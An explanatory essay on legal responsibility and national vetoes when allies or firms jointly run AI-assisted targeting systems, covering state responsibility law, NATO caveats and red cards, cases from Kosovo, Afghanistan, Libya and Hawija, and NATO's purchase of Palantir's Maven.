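# Who answers for a jointly deployed AI system when partners disagree on its limits

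## How responsibility is assigned when several parties run one system

In a joint deployment, two or more states or firms contribute parts, data, models, hosting or operators to one system. Allies do this when they feed data from their sensors into a common targeting program. Firms do it when a developer's model runs in a cloud company's data centres and reaches its users through a contractor. Partners often disagree about what the system may do, and each may set limits by forbidding some uses or allowing them only on certain conditions. No single rule determines who is responsible when one partner crosses another's limit and people are harmed. Lawyers work out an answer by combining the law of state responsibility, the law of armed conflict, contract law and tort law (which covers compensation for wrongful harm).

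Suppose two allies, Arland and Borland, run a strike system together. Arland trained the model that picks out targets, and it supplies the satellite images. Borland flies the drones. Arland's orders require an officer to approve each attack. Borland's orders let the drones fire on anything the model classifies as a military vehicle within a set area and time. One night a Borland drone destroys a minibus, killing eleven civilians.

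Who could have refused, who is responsible in law and who pays the families are separate questions, and their answers may differ. Arland may have been able to refuse because it had agreed a restriction in advance, or because it held a red card, a state's power to refuse a particular task or target for its own forces or assets. Arland might owe nothing even if it held a veto, or share the responsibility even if it had none. A state that is plainly responsible may never pay anyone.

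### Whose act it was

The rules on responsibility between states come mostly from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of independent jurists, which adopted its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to the state and breaches an obligation that binds it. Attribution means legally treating an act as the act of a particular state or organisation.

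Attribution is the easy part of the minibus case. Article 4 attributes the conduct of any state organ to the state, and Borland's drone crew belongs to its armed forces, which are a state organ. If Borland had hired a company to fly the drones, the company's conduct would also be attributed to Borland where Borland's law gave the company governmental powers (Article 5), or where the company acted on Borland's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8).

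Article 7 matters more to partners who set limits, because it makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A state therefore cannot use its own limit as a defence when its people break it. If an Arland officer had approved a batch of attacks without looking at them, in breach of Arland's own approval rule, those approvals would still be Arland's acts.

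Responsibility is harder to assign when one state lends staff to another, as when Arland lends Borland a team of analysts. Under Article 6, the analysts' conduct is attributed to Borland if they are exercising Borland's governmental authority. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan 2016), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that this rule is relevant to embedded troops and shared military assets. According to the Commission's commentary, the analysts must work under Borland's exclusive direction and control, not on instructions from Arland. If Arland keeps a veto over what they do, Borland does not have exclusive control, so their acts most likely remain Arland's responsibility.

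The next question is whether Borland breached an international obligation. Ignoring Arland's approval rule is not in itself a breach, because the rule is only a policy. The strike is unlawful only if it broke a rule that binds Borland, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The missing human approval may be good evidence that Borland took too few precautions. Arland can give its limit more legal force by making it a condition of something Borland needs. Under Article 20, consent removes the wrong towards the consenting state only so far as the act stays within that consent. If Arland lets the drones take off from its soil only for approved strikes, an unapproved strike wrongs Arland. Arland then has a complaint against Borland, though this does not give the families a claim.

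### Helping, directing and sharing

Arland supplied the model and the images but did not fire. The rule for suppliers is Article 16, on aid or assistance, under which a state that helps another state commit an unlawful act can be responsible in its own right. The helper must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helper had committed it. The International Court of Justice held in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, that this rule is customary law. The helper is responsible only for its help, not for the whole act, so it normally owes less.

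Not all help makes a state responsible for another state's unlawful act. The Commission's commentary refers in one place to a significant contribution and in another to a contribution "only to a minor degree"; Moynihan thinks the stricter standard, a significant contribution, should apply. In her examples, a state that lets another refuel bombers at its base on the way to an unlawful attack contributes significantly. A state that gives another's police ten jeeps for traffic duty probably does not, even if the gift frees ten older jeeps for a campaign against a rebel group. Providing a model that selects the targets is very similar to providing the refuelling base.

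The long-running dispute is over whether the helper must intend to facilitate the wrongful act or only know about it. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary adds that the helper must give the aid "with a view to facilitating the commission of that act", which sounds like intent. Those who think knowledge is enough point out that the word intent is missing from the article, and that hardly any state helps another in order to see the law broken. Those who want intent reply that most governments, including the United States, asked for it during the drafting, and that a knowledge test would deter states from ordinary cooperation. Moynihan favors intent, though without great enthusiasm.

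The importance of this dispute depends on how intent is defined. Moynihan draws a cautious analogy to the statute of the International Criminal Court, under which a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. On that definition, a supplier that is practically certain of the unlawful result intends it, even if it hopes for a different one, and this resolves much of the dispute. Neither camp thinks it is enough that the helper should have known. The Netherlands proposed that wording during the drafting, but the Commission did not adopt it. In Moynihan's view, however, a state is wilfully blind, and so has the knowledge that Article 16 requires, if it has credible evidence of illegality and deliberately avoids confirming it.

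With targeting software, a state can be nearly certain that some attacks will go wrong without knowing which. If Arland knows its model misreads one vehicle in fifty, for example, it can expect about ten errors over five hundred strikes. On the majority reading, this is probably not knowledge of a wrongful act, because that reading requires knowledge of specific illegality and not just of the background facts, and an attack that goes wrong is not always unlawful. Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, discusses almost the same coalition: one state passes on AI-generated targets that need further checking, and its partner attacks without adequate human approval. She argues, however, that the supplier becomes responsible once it is aware of what its partner is doing, for instance because targeting mistakes keep recurring.

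If any official whose acts count as the state's knows something, the state is treated as knowing it, even if no minister does. Courts also infer knowledge from circumstances, as the International Court of Justice did in 1949 when it found that Albania must have known of mines laid close to its coast. Partners who can read the same strike logs will therefore find it hard to claim that they did not know what the logs recorded.

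Article 16 contains no general duty to investigate, but some lawyers find one elsewhere. Wentker (2022), in *Partnered Operations and the Positive Duties of Co-Parties*, argues that states fighting on the same side of an armed conflict must take active steps over each other's conduct. He draws this partly from rules on precautions and on care for the wounded, and partly from the first article common to the four Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to "ensure respect" for the conventions. The United States and Australia reject the reading of that article under which states must act to keep others within the law, and Canada's government argued in court that the article did not apply to states not involved in a conflict. The Canadian argument largely doesn't affect Wentker's case, since he writes only about states that are involved. The American and Australian objection is more serious,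 though his case also rests on the duties of precaution. If he is right, Arland could not wait for proof of a pattern before acting.

Two further articles cover partners who do more than help. Under Article 17, a state that directs and controls another state in a wrongful act is responsible for the act itself if it knows the circumstances and the act would be wrongful for it too. In the commentary, control means domination, which goes well beyond oversight or influence. Arland might meet that test if it ran the system from its own headquarters and Borland's crews had to carry out each tasking, but not if the system only produced a ranked list of targets that Borland could accept or ignore.

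Article 47 covers several states responsible for the same act. An injured state may invoke the responsibility of each of them but may not recover more than its loss, and the article leaves intact any right of recourse between the responsible states. Article 47 would be the natural rule to apply if Arland's officers and Borland's crew had planned and carried out the strike together, though Moynihan admits that the line between joint action and significant help is not always easy to draw. It is also unclear whether each state owes the full sum. According to the commentary, domestic ideas of joint liability should not be read straight into the article. Scholars proposed the Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in 2020 to fill that gap.

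The International Court of Justice will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal position of an absent state, a principle that goes back to its 1954 judgment on gold looted from Rome. To find that Arland assisted Borland's crime, the court would first have to find that Borland committed it. If Borland has not accepted the court's jurisdiction, the claim against Arland will probably fail, however strong the evidence.

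### When an international organisation is in command

Coalitions often act through an organisation such as the UN or NATO. Article 57 of the 2001 articles leaves the responsibility of organisations to other rules, some of which the Commission adopted in 2011. Under Article 7 of the 2011 rules, when a state puts troops at an organisation's disposal, their conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has effective control over that conduct. For years governments treated this as an either-or test, so if the UN was found to be in control, the state that sent the troops was not responsible.

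In cases about Srebrenica, Dutch courts held that the same conduct can be attributed to both a state and an international organisation. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a UN "safe area", and killed around 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. Dutch peacekeepers under UN command made men who had taken refuge in their compound leave. Relatives of three of the dead sued the Netherlands, whose government answered that the soldiers' conduct was the UN's. The Hague Court of Appeal found for the relatives in 2011, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2013. Because both could be responsible, the judges did not need to decide whether the UN was also in control. The Court of Appeal had considered whether the Dutch government had the power to prevent its soldiers' conduct, not just what orders were given. When the men were made to leave, the government was taking part in decisions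 about the evacuation and could have stopped the soldiers.

That reasoning ties legal responsibility to the power to refuse, so it matters to coalitions that share a system. But the soldiers were already organs of the Dutch state and subject to Dutch discipline. It does not follow that a state with a veto over a foreign ally's drones would be responsible for the ally's strikes.

The later case shows that what a party pays may not reflect its share of responsibility. In 2019, in a suit by an association of bereaved families, the Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10 per cent of the losses of relatives of about 350 men who had been in the compound. The percentage was the court's estimate of the chance that the men would have survived had they been allowed to stay, not a division of fault between the Dutch, the UN and the killers. The Court of Appeal had put that chance at 30 per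 cent. The UN paid nothing because it has immunity from suit in national courts.

### Whether AI changes the analysis

The points so far apply whether or not the system is an AI, but Boutin thinks AI complicates attribution. She argues that attribution has always been based on what people do or fail to do, so applying it to a machine's error means finding the human conduct behind the error. When a soldier uses image recognition as an aid and can see the object himself, the conduct is his. The operator of an air-defence battery in automatic mode has only seconds to intervene and little idea of what is happening, so the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the battery and set its parameters. Programs that recommend targets fall in between. An operator formally decides, but often cannot test the recommendations because they arrive so quickly and in such numbers. It is then sounder to attribute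 the error to the decision of those who adopted the system. In each case the person works for the state, and Boutin finds no gap in state responsibility.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same conclusion more directly. She argues that military AI raises no unique issue for state responsibility, because a commander has to authorise the use of any weapon in accordance with the law, and the state answers for the commander. In her view, the real difficulty predates AI. The law of armed conflict is unclear about whether an honest mistake that kills civilians breaches the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and direct attacks only at fighters. If she is right, Borland's best defence would be to argue that a human pilot who made the same error in good faith would have broken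 no rule.

Pacholska and Boutin disagree less than is often suggested. Pacholska expressly leaves a state's duties before deployment to other writers, and those duties are the main subject of Boutin's article. Boutin points out that a breach doesn't require damage, so a state can be responsible before anyone fires. She derives the duties from the undertaking to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions, from human rights law, and from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges its parties to check the legality of a new weapon before using it. On her account, a state must build the law's requirements into a system from the start and halt or redesign one that cannot meet them. A state that buys a system must test it and seek information from the supplier, and neither secrecy nor complexity excuses a failure to do so. Arland, and then Borland, would therefore have had to ask whether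 Arland's model could tell a minibus from a troop carrier.

Pacholska and Boutin disagree, however, about systems that could rewrite their own rules of operation, which do not yet exist. If states ever used them, Pacholska would treat them as agents of the state, much like its organs, so their actions would directly count as the state's own. Boutin sees how that would work but dislikes it, because it treats software as having a kind of agency and weakens the case for keeping people in charge.

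Boutin's design duties are the more useful idea for partners today because they apply to the state that built the system as well as the one that fired it. But they are hard to enforce. Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol, and the United States is not one. Boutin concedes that distinction and proportionality may not be reducible to code, so partners could dispute what a careful designer would have done. And a breach that has injured nobody rarely leads to a claim.

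### Dividing the bill

Unlike states, which argue mostly about responsibility, firms argue about money, and private law has cruder rules for settling those disputes. For example, a model might cause a loss of 10 million, and a court might assign 50 per cent of the fault to its developer, 30 per cent to the cloud company that hosted it and 20 per cent to the contractor that ran it.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share of the 10 million in damages. The developer owes 5 million, and the other two parties owe 3 million and 2 million. The victim has to pursue all three to recover the full amount. If the developer has no assets left, the victim collects 5 million from the other two and bears the remaining 5 million.

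Under joint and several liability, the victim may claim the whole 10 million from any one of the liable parties, and will choose one that has money, say the contractor. The contractor then has recourse, which is the right to recover the other parties' shares from them. If everyone is solvent, it recovers 5 million from the developer and 3 million from the cloud company, and bears only its own share of 2 million. If the developer is insolvent, the contractor recovers only the 3 million and bears 7 million for a fifth of the fault. Some legal systems reduce this burden by dividing the missing share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. The developer's 5 million is then split three to two, so the cloud company bears 6 million in all and the contractor 4 million.

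An indemnity is a contractual promise to bear another party's losses. If the cloud company has promised the contractor a full indemnity, the cloud company ends up bearing the entire 10 million. An indemnity from the developer would have been worth nothing. The victim never signed the contract, so his rights do not change and he may still sue the contractor.

| With the developer insolvent (millions) | Victim recovers | Cloud company bears | Contractor bears |
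|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Joint and several, victim sues the contractor | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Joint and several, missing share spread by fault | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Joint and several, cloud company indemnifies the contractor | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The choice between these rules therefore mainly determines who bears the risk that a liable party cannot pay. The European Union's product liability law puts that risk on the businesses. States seldom go bankrupt, but immunity has much the same effect. When a party with a large share of the fault is immune, the loss falls on the victim or on whichever partner can be sued.

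### How far governments really disagree

Arland and Borland are invented, and they disagree more sharply than any real allies do in their written policies. The US rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 text requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It bans no class of weapon and does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as weapons that defend bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

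Germany would outlaw part of what the directive leaves open. Its 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban. In 2022 it joined France and five other European states in proposing to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. That prohibition is narrow and, like the directive, the German position does not require approval of every attack. The two governments disagree over whether binding international rules should settle the matter or each state should decide for itself what level of judgment is appropriate. Two allies could work together for years without noticing this disagreement, until one of them switched on a mode that the other would not have used.

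Governments had a chance to narrow that difference in November 2026, at a review conference in Geneva of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on the subject. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls. Seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer then proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

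The conference kept the two-year timetable but dropped the commitment to a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will work out "an international instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it is binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of a binding agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted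 it.

The convention works by consensus, so a majority could not decide the matter, and a few determined states can block a rule for everyone. A refusal inside a military coalition usually has a much smaller effect, because the objecting state withholds its own aircraft or data and its partners may go ahead without them.

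## National caveats and red cards in NATO operations

NATO lets its members join an operation without agreeing to do everything in it. The allies approve a common plan and rules of engagement, which define when and how their militaries may use force. Each government may then add national caveats, which restrict what its own forces and equipment will do under the plan. For example, a government can vote for a bombing campaign but bar its pilots from attacking some targets.

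Allies differ less in which law binds them than in how they interpret it. *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (Goddard, 2017) gives the example of economic targets. Most NATO members accept an oil refinery as a lawful target only if it contributes to military action, for instance by fuelling tanks. The United States also accepts property that merely sustains the war effort. *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (Articles of War, 2024) cites the Islamic State group's oil trade and the Taliban's drug income as examples. Even allies that agree on the test can disagree about whether a particular building meets it. They also face different risks in court, since the European Court of Human Rights can issue a binding judgment against a European ally but not against the United States.

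Goddard describes two ways a coalition can handle differing national rules. All members can follow the strictest member's rules, which is simple but stops some of them from doing things they consider lawful. Or each can follow its own rules, which leaves the commander with forces that behave differently in the same situation. In practice, coalitions settle somewhere between the two, and common rules are more useful when the forces are more closely mixed.

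### The matrix and the soldier's two rulebooks

To keep track of the differences, coalition staffs draw up a matrix. Larkin and Bartels (2020), in *A Foreign Perspective on Legal Interoperability*, define it as a table of the formal national limits that prevent a multinational commander from using national assets fully in line with the approved plan. Suppose that Arland and Borland, the two invented allies of the previous section, join a NATO operation with a third, Corland. Part of their matrix might look like this:

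| | Arland | Borland | Corland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike industry that only finances the war | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strike where staff expect civilian deaths | Within the commander's limit | Within the commander's limit | Only if the minister approves |
| Strike a target that software has identified | Only if an officer approves each attack | Yes | Only if its own analysts confirm it |
| Refuel other states' bombers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

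A planner choosing forces to bomb a refinery can see from the caveat matrix that Corland's should not be sent. But the matrix lists only the restrictions that governments knew in advance and chose to disclose. Goddard warns that NATO's formal caveats may not reveal every difference between allies. For example, allies may agree to attack members of an armed group without settling how sure they must be that someone is a member.

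National orders come below the matrix. A soldier in a coalition may be under both the coalition's rules of engagement and his own country's. He has to obey both, so in practice he follows the stricter rule.

Governments keep this control partly because courts are likely to hold them responsible anyway. In 2004 an Iraqi man, Azhar Jaloud, was shot dead at a Dutch-led checkpoint in Iraq that was under the operational control of a British headquarters. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2014 that the soldiers' conduct was still attributable to the Netherlands, which had kept full command and its own rules on the use of force, even though foreign officers may have given the daily orders. The court found the Dutch investigation inadequate and ordered the Netherlands to pay Jaloud's father 25,000 euros. Goddard notes that the reasoning is somewhat circular, since the control states keep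 is a large part of what makes them responsible.

### One target from the council to the cockpit

NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2021), divides the process into six phases. In a hypothetical case, the refinery sells its oil abroad and the proceeds pay for the enemy's army.

In the first phase the North Atlantic Council, where all the allies sit, approves sets of targets, such as air defences or the oil industry. The Council works by consensus, so if Corland refuses to approve the oil industry set, NATO may not bomb refineries at all. No later refusal by a single ally has that effect. Corland does not want to wreck the operation, so it approves the set and enters a caveat.

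In the second phase, analysts compile a folder on the refinery, and a board under the commander validates the refinery as a target. A legal adviser reviews the folder, but the commander is responsible for the decision. Corland can intervene by declining to supply intelligence, which NATO gets largely from its members. It can also declare the refinery sensitive and begin a review in its own capital, even if nobody at NATO considers it sensitive. NATO asks governments to announce such reviews well in advance because they take time.

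The third phase matches the target with a weapon and estimates the civilian harm. NATO lacks some of the tools for this and depends on its members for precise coordinates, damage estimates and the choice of munition. A member could delay a strike by not making these calculations. In the fourth phase the commander approves a prioritised list, after considering the caveats that national representatives have raised.

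The red card comes in the fifth phase. If the air operations centre assigns the refinery to Corland's jets, either by mistake or because no others are free, Corland's red-card holder reviews the strike at the same time as the coalition commander. The red-card holder is an officer posted there with access to a national lawyer, and needs the commander's images and intelligence to decide properly. At Hawija in Iraq in 2015, a state had a veto but lacked this information. NATO's doctrine recognises a "national approval authority" who can veto the nation's part in an operation. This authority is separate from NATO's own authority to order the attack, so the red-card holder doesn't have to persuade anyone. The crew makes the final check and must break off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or if the civilian harm would be excessive.

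The sixth phase is damage assessment. If the refinery is still working, staff may recommend a second strike, and Corland may have to refuse again.

When Corland plays its red card, the planners will usually look for another country to carry out the strike. Arland accepts the American reading, so its aircraft are assigned instead. Corland's pilots take no part in the strike, but the refinery is still bombed. Corland may still be involved, because its tankers will refuel any country's bombers. If the strike is unlawful, the refuelling could count as aid or assistance. A careful government would write its caveat to cover tankers too.

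### Kosovo: approval by capitals

In 1999 NATO, which then had nineteen members, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. The Council approved the campaign in phases, and a few governments, chiefly those in Washington, London and Paris, also reviewed the most sensitive targets. President Jacques Chirac later claimed credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, complained to the US Senate that a country contributing less than 8 per cent of the effort should not be able to restrict the American crews responsible for 70 per cent of it.

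A member's refusal did not always last. Human Rights Watch reported that NATO had planned to bomb the headquarters of Serbian state television on 12 April but postponed the attack because France disapproved. NATO bombed the building on 23 April, killing sixteen people. Relatives and a survivor sued the seventeen NATO members that belonged to the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the case in 2001 because the victims had not been within those states' jurisdiction, so it never examined who had approved the attack. A Serbian court convicted the station's director of failing to evacuate the building, and he was the only person who went to prison over the deaths.

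Allied vetoes also had little effect on missions that the United States planned separately. It kept stealth bombers and cruise missiles under American orders, and the French defence ministry later criticised it for running part of the war outside NATO's procedures. On 7 May one of those bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency, and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States, which had bypassed its partners, paid the compensation alone, with 4.5 million dollars going to the bereaved and injured and 28 million for the building. China could press its claim in a way that a Serbian family could not.

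### Afghanistan: a hundred caveats

In 2006 General James Jones, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, counted 102 caveats among the forces in Afghanistan and considered about 50 of them operationally significant. Many were geographical. German troops stayed in the north and Italian troops in the west, and could go south to help allies only in an emergency. Other caveats kept some contingents from fighting at night or taking part in offensive operations. Until 2009 the card that German soldiers carried set tight limits on when they could shoot. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2008 that German special forces had found a Taliban commander suspected of a deadly bombing but let him get away because they were not allowed to kill him unless he attacked.

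The political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman traced the caveats largely to domestic politics. A coalition cabinet has to satisfy its most reluctant party, whereas a president or a one-party government can leave more decisions to military officers. They also found unlisted restrictions, such as a requirement that commanders telephone their capital before moving.

Most of the evidence that caveats did harm comes from frustrated commanders. Casualties give some idea of the unequal risk. Canada lost 158 soldiers from a force of up to about 3,000, most of it in Kandahar in the south. Germany lost 59 from a force that reached about 5,000. The difference does not measure the effect of the caveats, because the south was far more violent, but the most important caveats were meant to keep troops out of the south. In 2008 a Canadian government panel recommended that Canada keep fighting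 in the south only if an ally sent another thousand troops.

A restriction on a state's own forces doesn't necessarily limit what its officers can ask of others. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz called in two American jets against fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The pilots asked more than once whether they should first fly low to scatter the people around the tankers, and he said no. The bombs killed around a hundred people, many of them civilians. The pilots could have refused, but they relied on his account of what was on the ground. Germany paid 5,000 dollars per affected family without accepting liability, and in 2016 its highest civil court rejected a claim for more.

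### Libya and the shared radar aircraft

In March 2011 Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya. It then had to decide what to do about NATO's AWACS aircraft, which carry a large radar and direct other aircraft. NATO owns the fleet jointly and flies it from Geilenkirchen in Germany with mixed crews, about a third of them German at the time. Corland can keep its own jets on the ground, but Germany could not ground only its share of a jointly owned aircraft.

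Germany withdrew its people from the flights over the Mediterranean. Crew members from other countries took over, and the campaign continued. Within days the German parliament approved up to 300 personnel for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, to relieve the allies who had replaced its crews. The refusal held, but Germany in effect helped to staff the Libyan operation by taking on other work. That summer the defence ministry confirmed that about a dozen German soldiers were helping to select targets at a NATO headquarters in Italy.

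In 1993 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to order German crew members off AWACS flights over Bosnia, partly because removing them would have endangered the whole operation and the country's standing with its allies. A partner's veto over a shared system therefore has little effect if the others have spare crews. Without spare crews, the objecting partner can stop everyone, but will come under great pressure not to.

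It was even harder to establish who was responsible for civilian deaths in Libya than in Kosovo. Human Rights Watch documented 72 civilians killed in eight NATO strikes. NATO would not say which country's aircraft had carried them out, so the families could not identify a state to sue. In January 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Denmark had acknowledged taking part in two strikes that probably killed fourteen civilians, the first participant to do so. A state that uses a red card has a record of what it declined to bomb, but victims cannot use that record while the coalition keeps it secret.

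### Whether caveats are worth the trouble

The complaint about delay has grown stronger as wars have become faster. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) recalls that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya. He blames much of this on the targeting system itself, including scarce specialists, slow data, and legal and political friction among allies. Caveats are only one of several causes he gives. He says a war against an equal opponent would require hundreds of targets a day, and he wants governments to delegate authority before it starts. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, now advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing of the kind he recommends, but his account of Libya is first-hand.

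Defenders of caveats reply that the alternative to a restricted contingent is often no contingent. This can't be tested directly, but the Afghan war offers suggestive evidence. The Netherlands and Canada, which had fought in the south with few caveats, ended their combat missions there in 2010 and 2011, while Germany kept troops in Afghanistan until 2021. Members also contribute legitimacy, bases and money. On balance, the reply seems right for wars that governments choose to join. It is weaker for the defence of NATO's own territory, where the allies would have less freedom to stay out and much less time.

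### What NATO bought from Palantir

NATO agreed in March 2025 to buy a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's operations from its headquarters in Belgium. NATO said the purchase took six months, one of the fastest in its history, and did not publish the price.

Maven shows satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and written reports on one screen. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and users can turn a mark into a target nomination, compare the available weapons and pass the task on. NATO announced that it would use the system, with the help of large language models, to combine intelligence, support targeting and planning, and speed up decisions. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, reports that the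 American armed forces use Maven to host, manage and automate parts of their targeting work.

In its announcement, NATO did not say how the software handles national caveats, whether a member can set its own confidence thresholds, or whether a red-card holder can block a target inside the system. NATO owns no bombers, so a strike on a target nominated by Maven still needs a national weapon and, under the doctrine, national consent. It is much less clear what a government can do about the nomination itself.

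European objections have mostly concerned the supplier. An internal Swiss army assessment, which the magazine *Republik* reported in 2025, advised against Palantir because American authorities might gain access to the data. Switzerland is not in NATO, but France, a member, had already commissioned a military data platform from French firms to avoid the same dependence. The Estonian defence research centre ICDS (2026) writes that European allies had assumed AI weapons bought from the United States would comply with NATO's agreed principles for responsible use. Washington has since moved away from many of the concerns behind those principles and now prioritises speed. A European government that relied on a common standard may now have to write its own caveat.

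### Refusing at the speed of software

Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, saw early that AI would shorten the time allies have to reach agreement. A country acting alone also has less time, but it doesn't have to consult anyone. He also expected allies to differ in how much they trust AI. In a 2018 survey, 43 per cent of respondents in Turkey said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent in Canada. The survey is old and covered the public rather than military officers. His point that most AI systems cannot explain their conclusions is less dated, and it means that an ally that doubts a recommendation has little to examine.

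As the pace of strikes rises, red-card holders have less time to review each target. Tollast and colleagues cite reports that American and Israeli forces carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first twelve hours of their campaign in February 2026, an average of one every 48 seconds. At the Libyan rate of about 25 targets a day, one officer on continuous watch would have had almost an hour for each. At 300 a day, the officer would have under five minutes. A red-card holder checks only the targets assigned to his own country, so a state that flies a tenth of the missions would still have about 48 minutes per target at that rate. But one European general spoke of wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day. If forces struck them all, that state would have under five minutes per target to study the images, consult a lawyer and perhaps call a minister.

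The places where Corland could refuse do not all suffer equally:

| Where a state can refuse | What happens when software nominates hundreds of targets a day |
|---|---|
| Council approval of target sets | Survives, but a model now decides which objects belong to the set |
| Caveat matrix | Survives, and works faster, if the caveat can be written as a rule |
| Review of sensitive targets in the capital | Survives for planned strikes, too slow for most moving targets |
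| Red card on one strike | Survives as a power, but the officer may have no time to find a reason to use it |
| Withdrawal of crews or data | Survives, but cannot undo what the system has already learned |

The matrix would gain most from software, which could remove refineries from Corland's list instantly, without the risk of someone forgetting. A caveat such as "only if the expected harm is not excessive" is harder to automate because someone has to judge each case. Corland would also have to trust whoever maintains the settings and reveal limits that it might prefer to keep from its allies.

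The red card's effect depends much on what the system does when the officer does not answer in time. If it treats silence as consent, the veto means little when the officer has many requests to review. Treating silence as refusal keeps Corland in control of its aircraft, but the software can offer the target to Arland a second later. A human planner who has to find another squadron may wonder why the first one refused. Automatic reassignment would remove that chance for doubt, unless the system had to show Corland's reasons to the next state.

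Tollast and colleagues do not expect ministers or senior officials to keep their present role, because hundreds of strikes a day would leave no time for it. Junior commanders would have to decide on most fleeting targets. The study found less agreement on safeguards. One British planning document has the principle "automation by default, human by exception", and some interviewees doubted that such rigorous legal checks were needed against an enemy who ignores them. The researchers reply that checks inherently take time, so nobody should expect them to speed things up. Four companies that sell defence technology supported the study, which makes its caution about automation more persuasive.

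Where allied systems are not connected, one ally's software may reject a target because civilians are nearby while another's marks the same place as a legitimate target. Connected systems could share the warning, but they would also share errors. Lin-Greenberg worried that an enemy could corrupt the data of the least protected ally and so mislead the rest. Officers from several states might then check the same false data and all approve the target, so their power to veto it would not prevent the mistake.

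A national objection is harder to enforce in shared software than aboard an AWACS aircraft. Germany could take its people off the aircraft, and everyone could see that they had gone. If Corland objects to the way Maven selects targets, it can stop sending data and recall its staff, but its old images may already have helped train the models or fill the target folders. In NATO's offensive cyber operations, by contrast, each ally keeps control of its own tools throughout and gives NATO enough information for a legal review. The same arrangement for targeting models would preserve a real veto, but NATO would lose the common picture it bought Maven to provide.

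## The 2015 Hawija airstrike and a veto held without information

In the war against the Islamic State group, Dutch officers held a "red card" that let them refuse targets, but they saw little of the intelligence behind those targets. The Netherlands joined the American-led coalition in October 2014 and based six F-16s in Jordan. An American-run operations centre in Qatar assigned their missions. On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two of the jets bombed a factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija where Islamic State made car bombs. Explosives inside the factory blew up and wrecked buildings far beyond it. The official count is at least 70 civilians killed. PAX's *Ten years after Hawija* (2025), a timeline by a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for the victims, puts the number above 85.

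Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an independent inquiry led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager and better known as the Sorgdrager Commission. The government set it up in 2020 after pressure from parliament.

### How the target reached the Dutch

American analysts located the factory in December 2014. It was a group of sheds in an industrial zone, half encircled by three residential neighbourhoods. In thirteen image scans up to the end of April, the analysts saw activity inside the site only three times. By late May the coalition had detected home-made explosives there about six times, but the Sorgdrager Commission found no sign that anyone had estimated the quantity. All the American intelligence agencies had to agree to the target. The CIA agreed but noted that the neighbourhood next to the site meant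 a strike could harm civilians.

The analysts first proposed five 500-pound bombs. The coalition allowed only attacks that it expected to kill no civilians, and this plan failed the test. Planners replaced four of the heavy bombs with five lighter ones, and the estimate changed:

| Plan | Civilian deaths expected |
|---|---|
| Five 500-pound bombs | One or more |
| One 500-pound and five 250-pound bombs, by day | One, the site's guard |
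| The same six bombs, at night | None |

Only the United States and the Netherlands had the lighter bombs. Dutch officers believed the request came to them because the Americans were using theirs in Syria that week.

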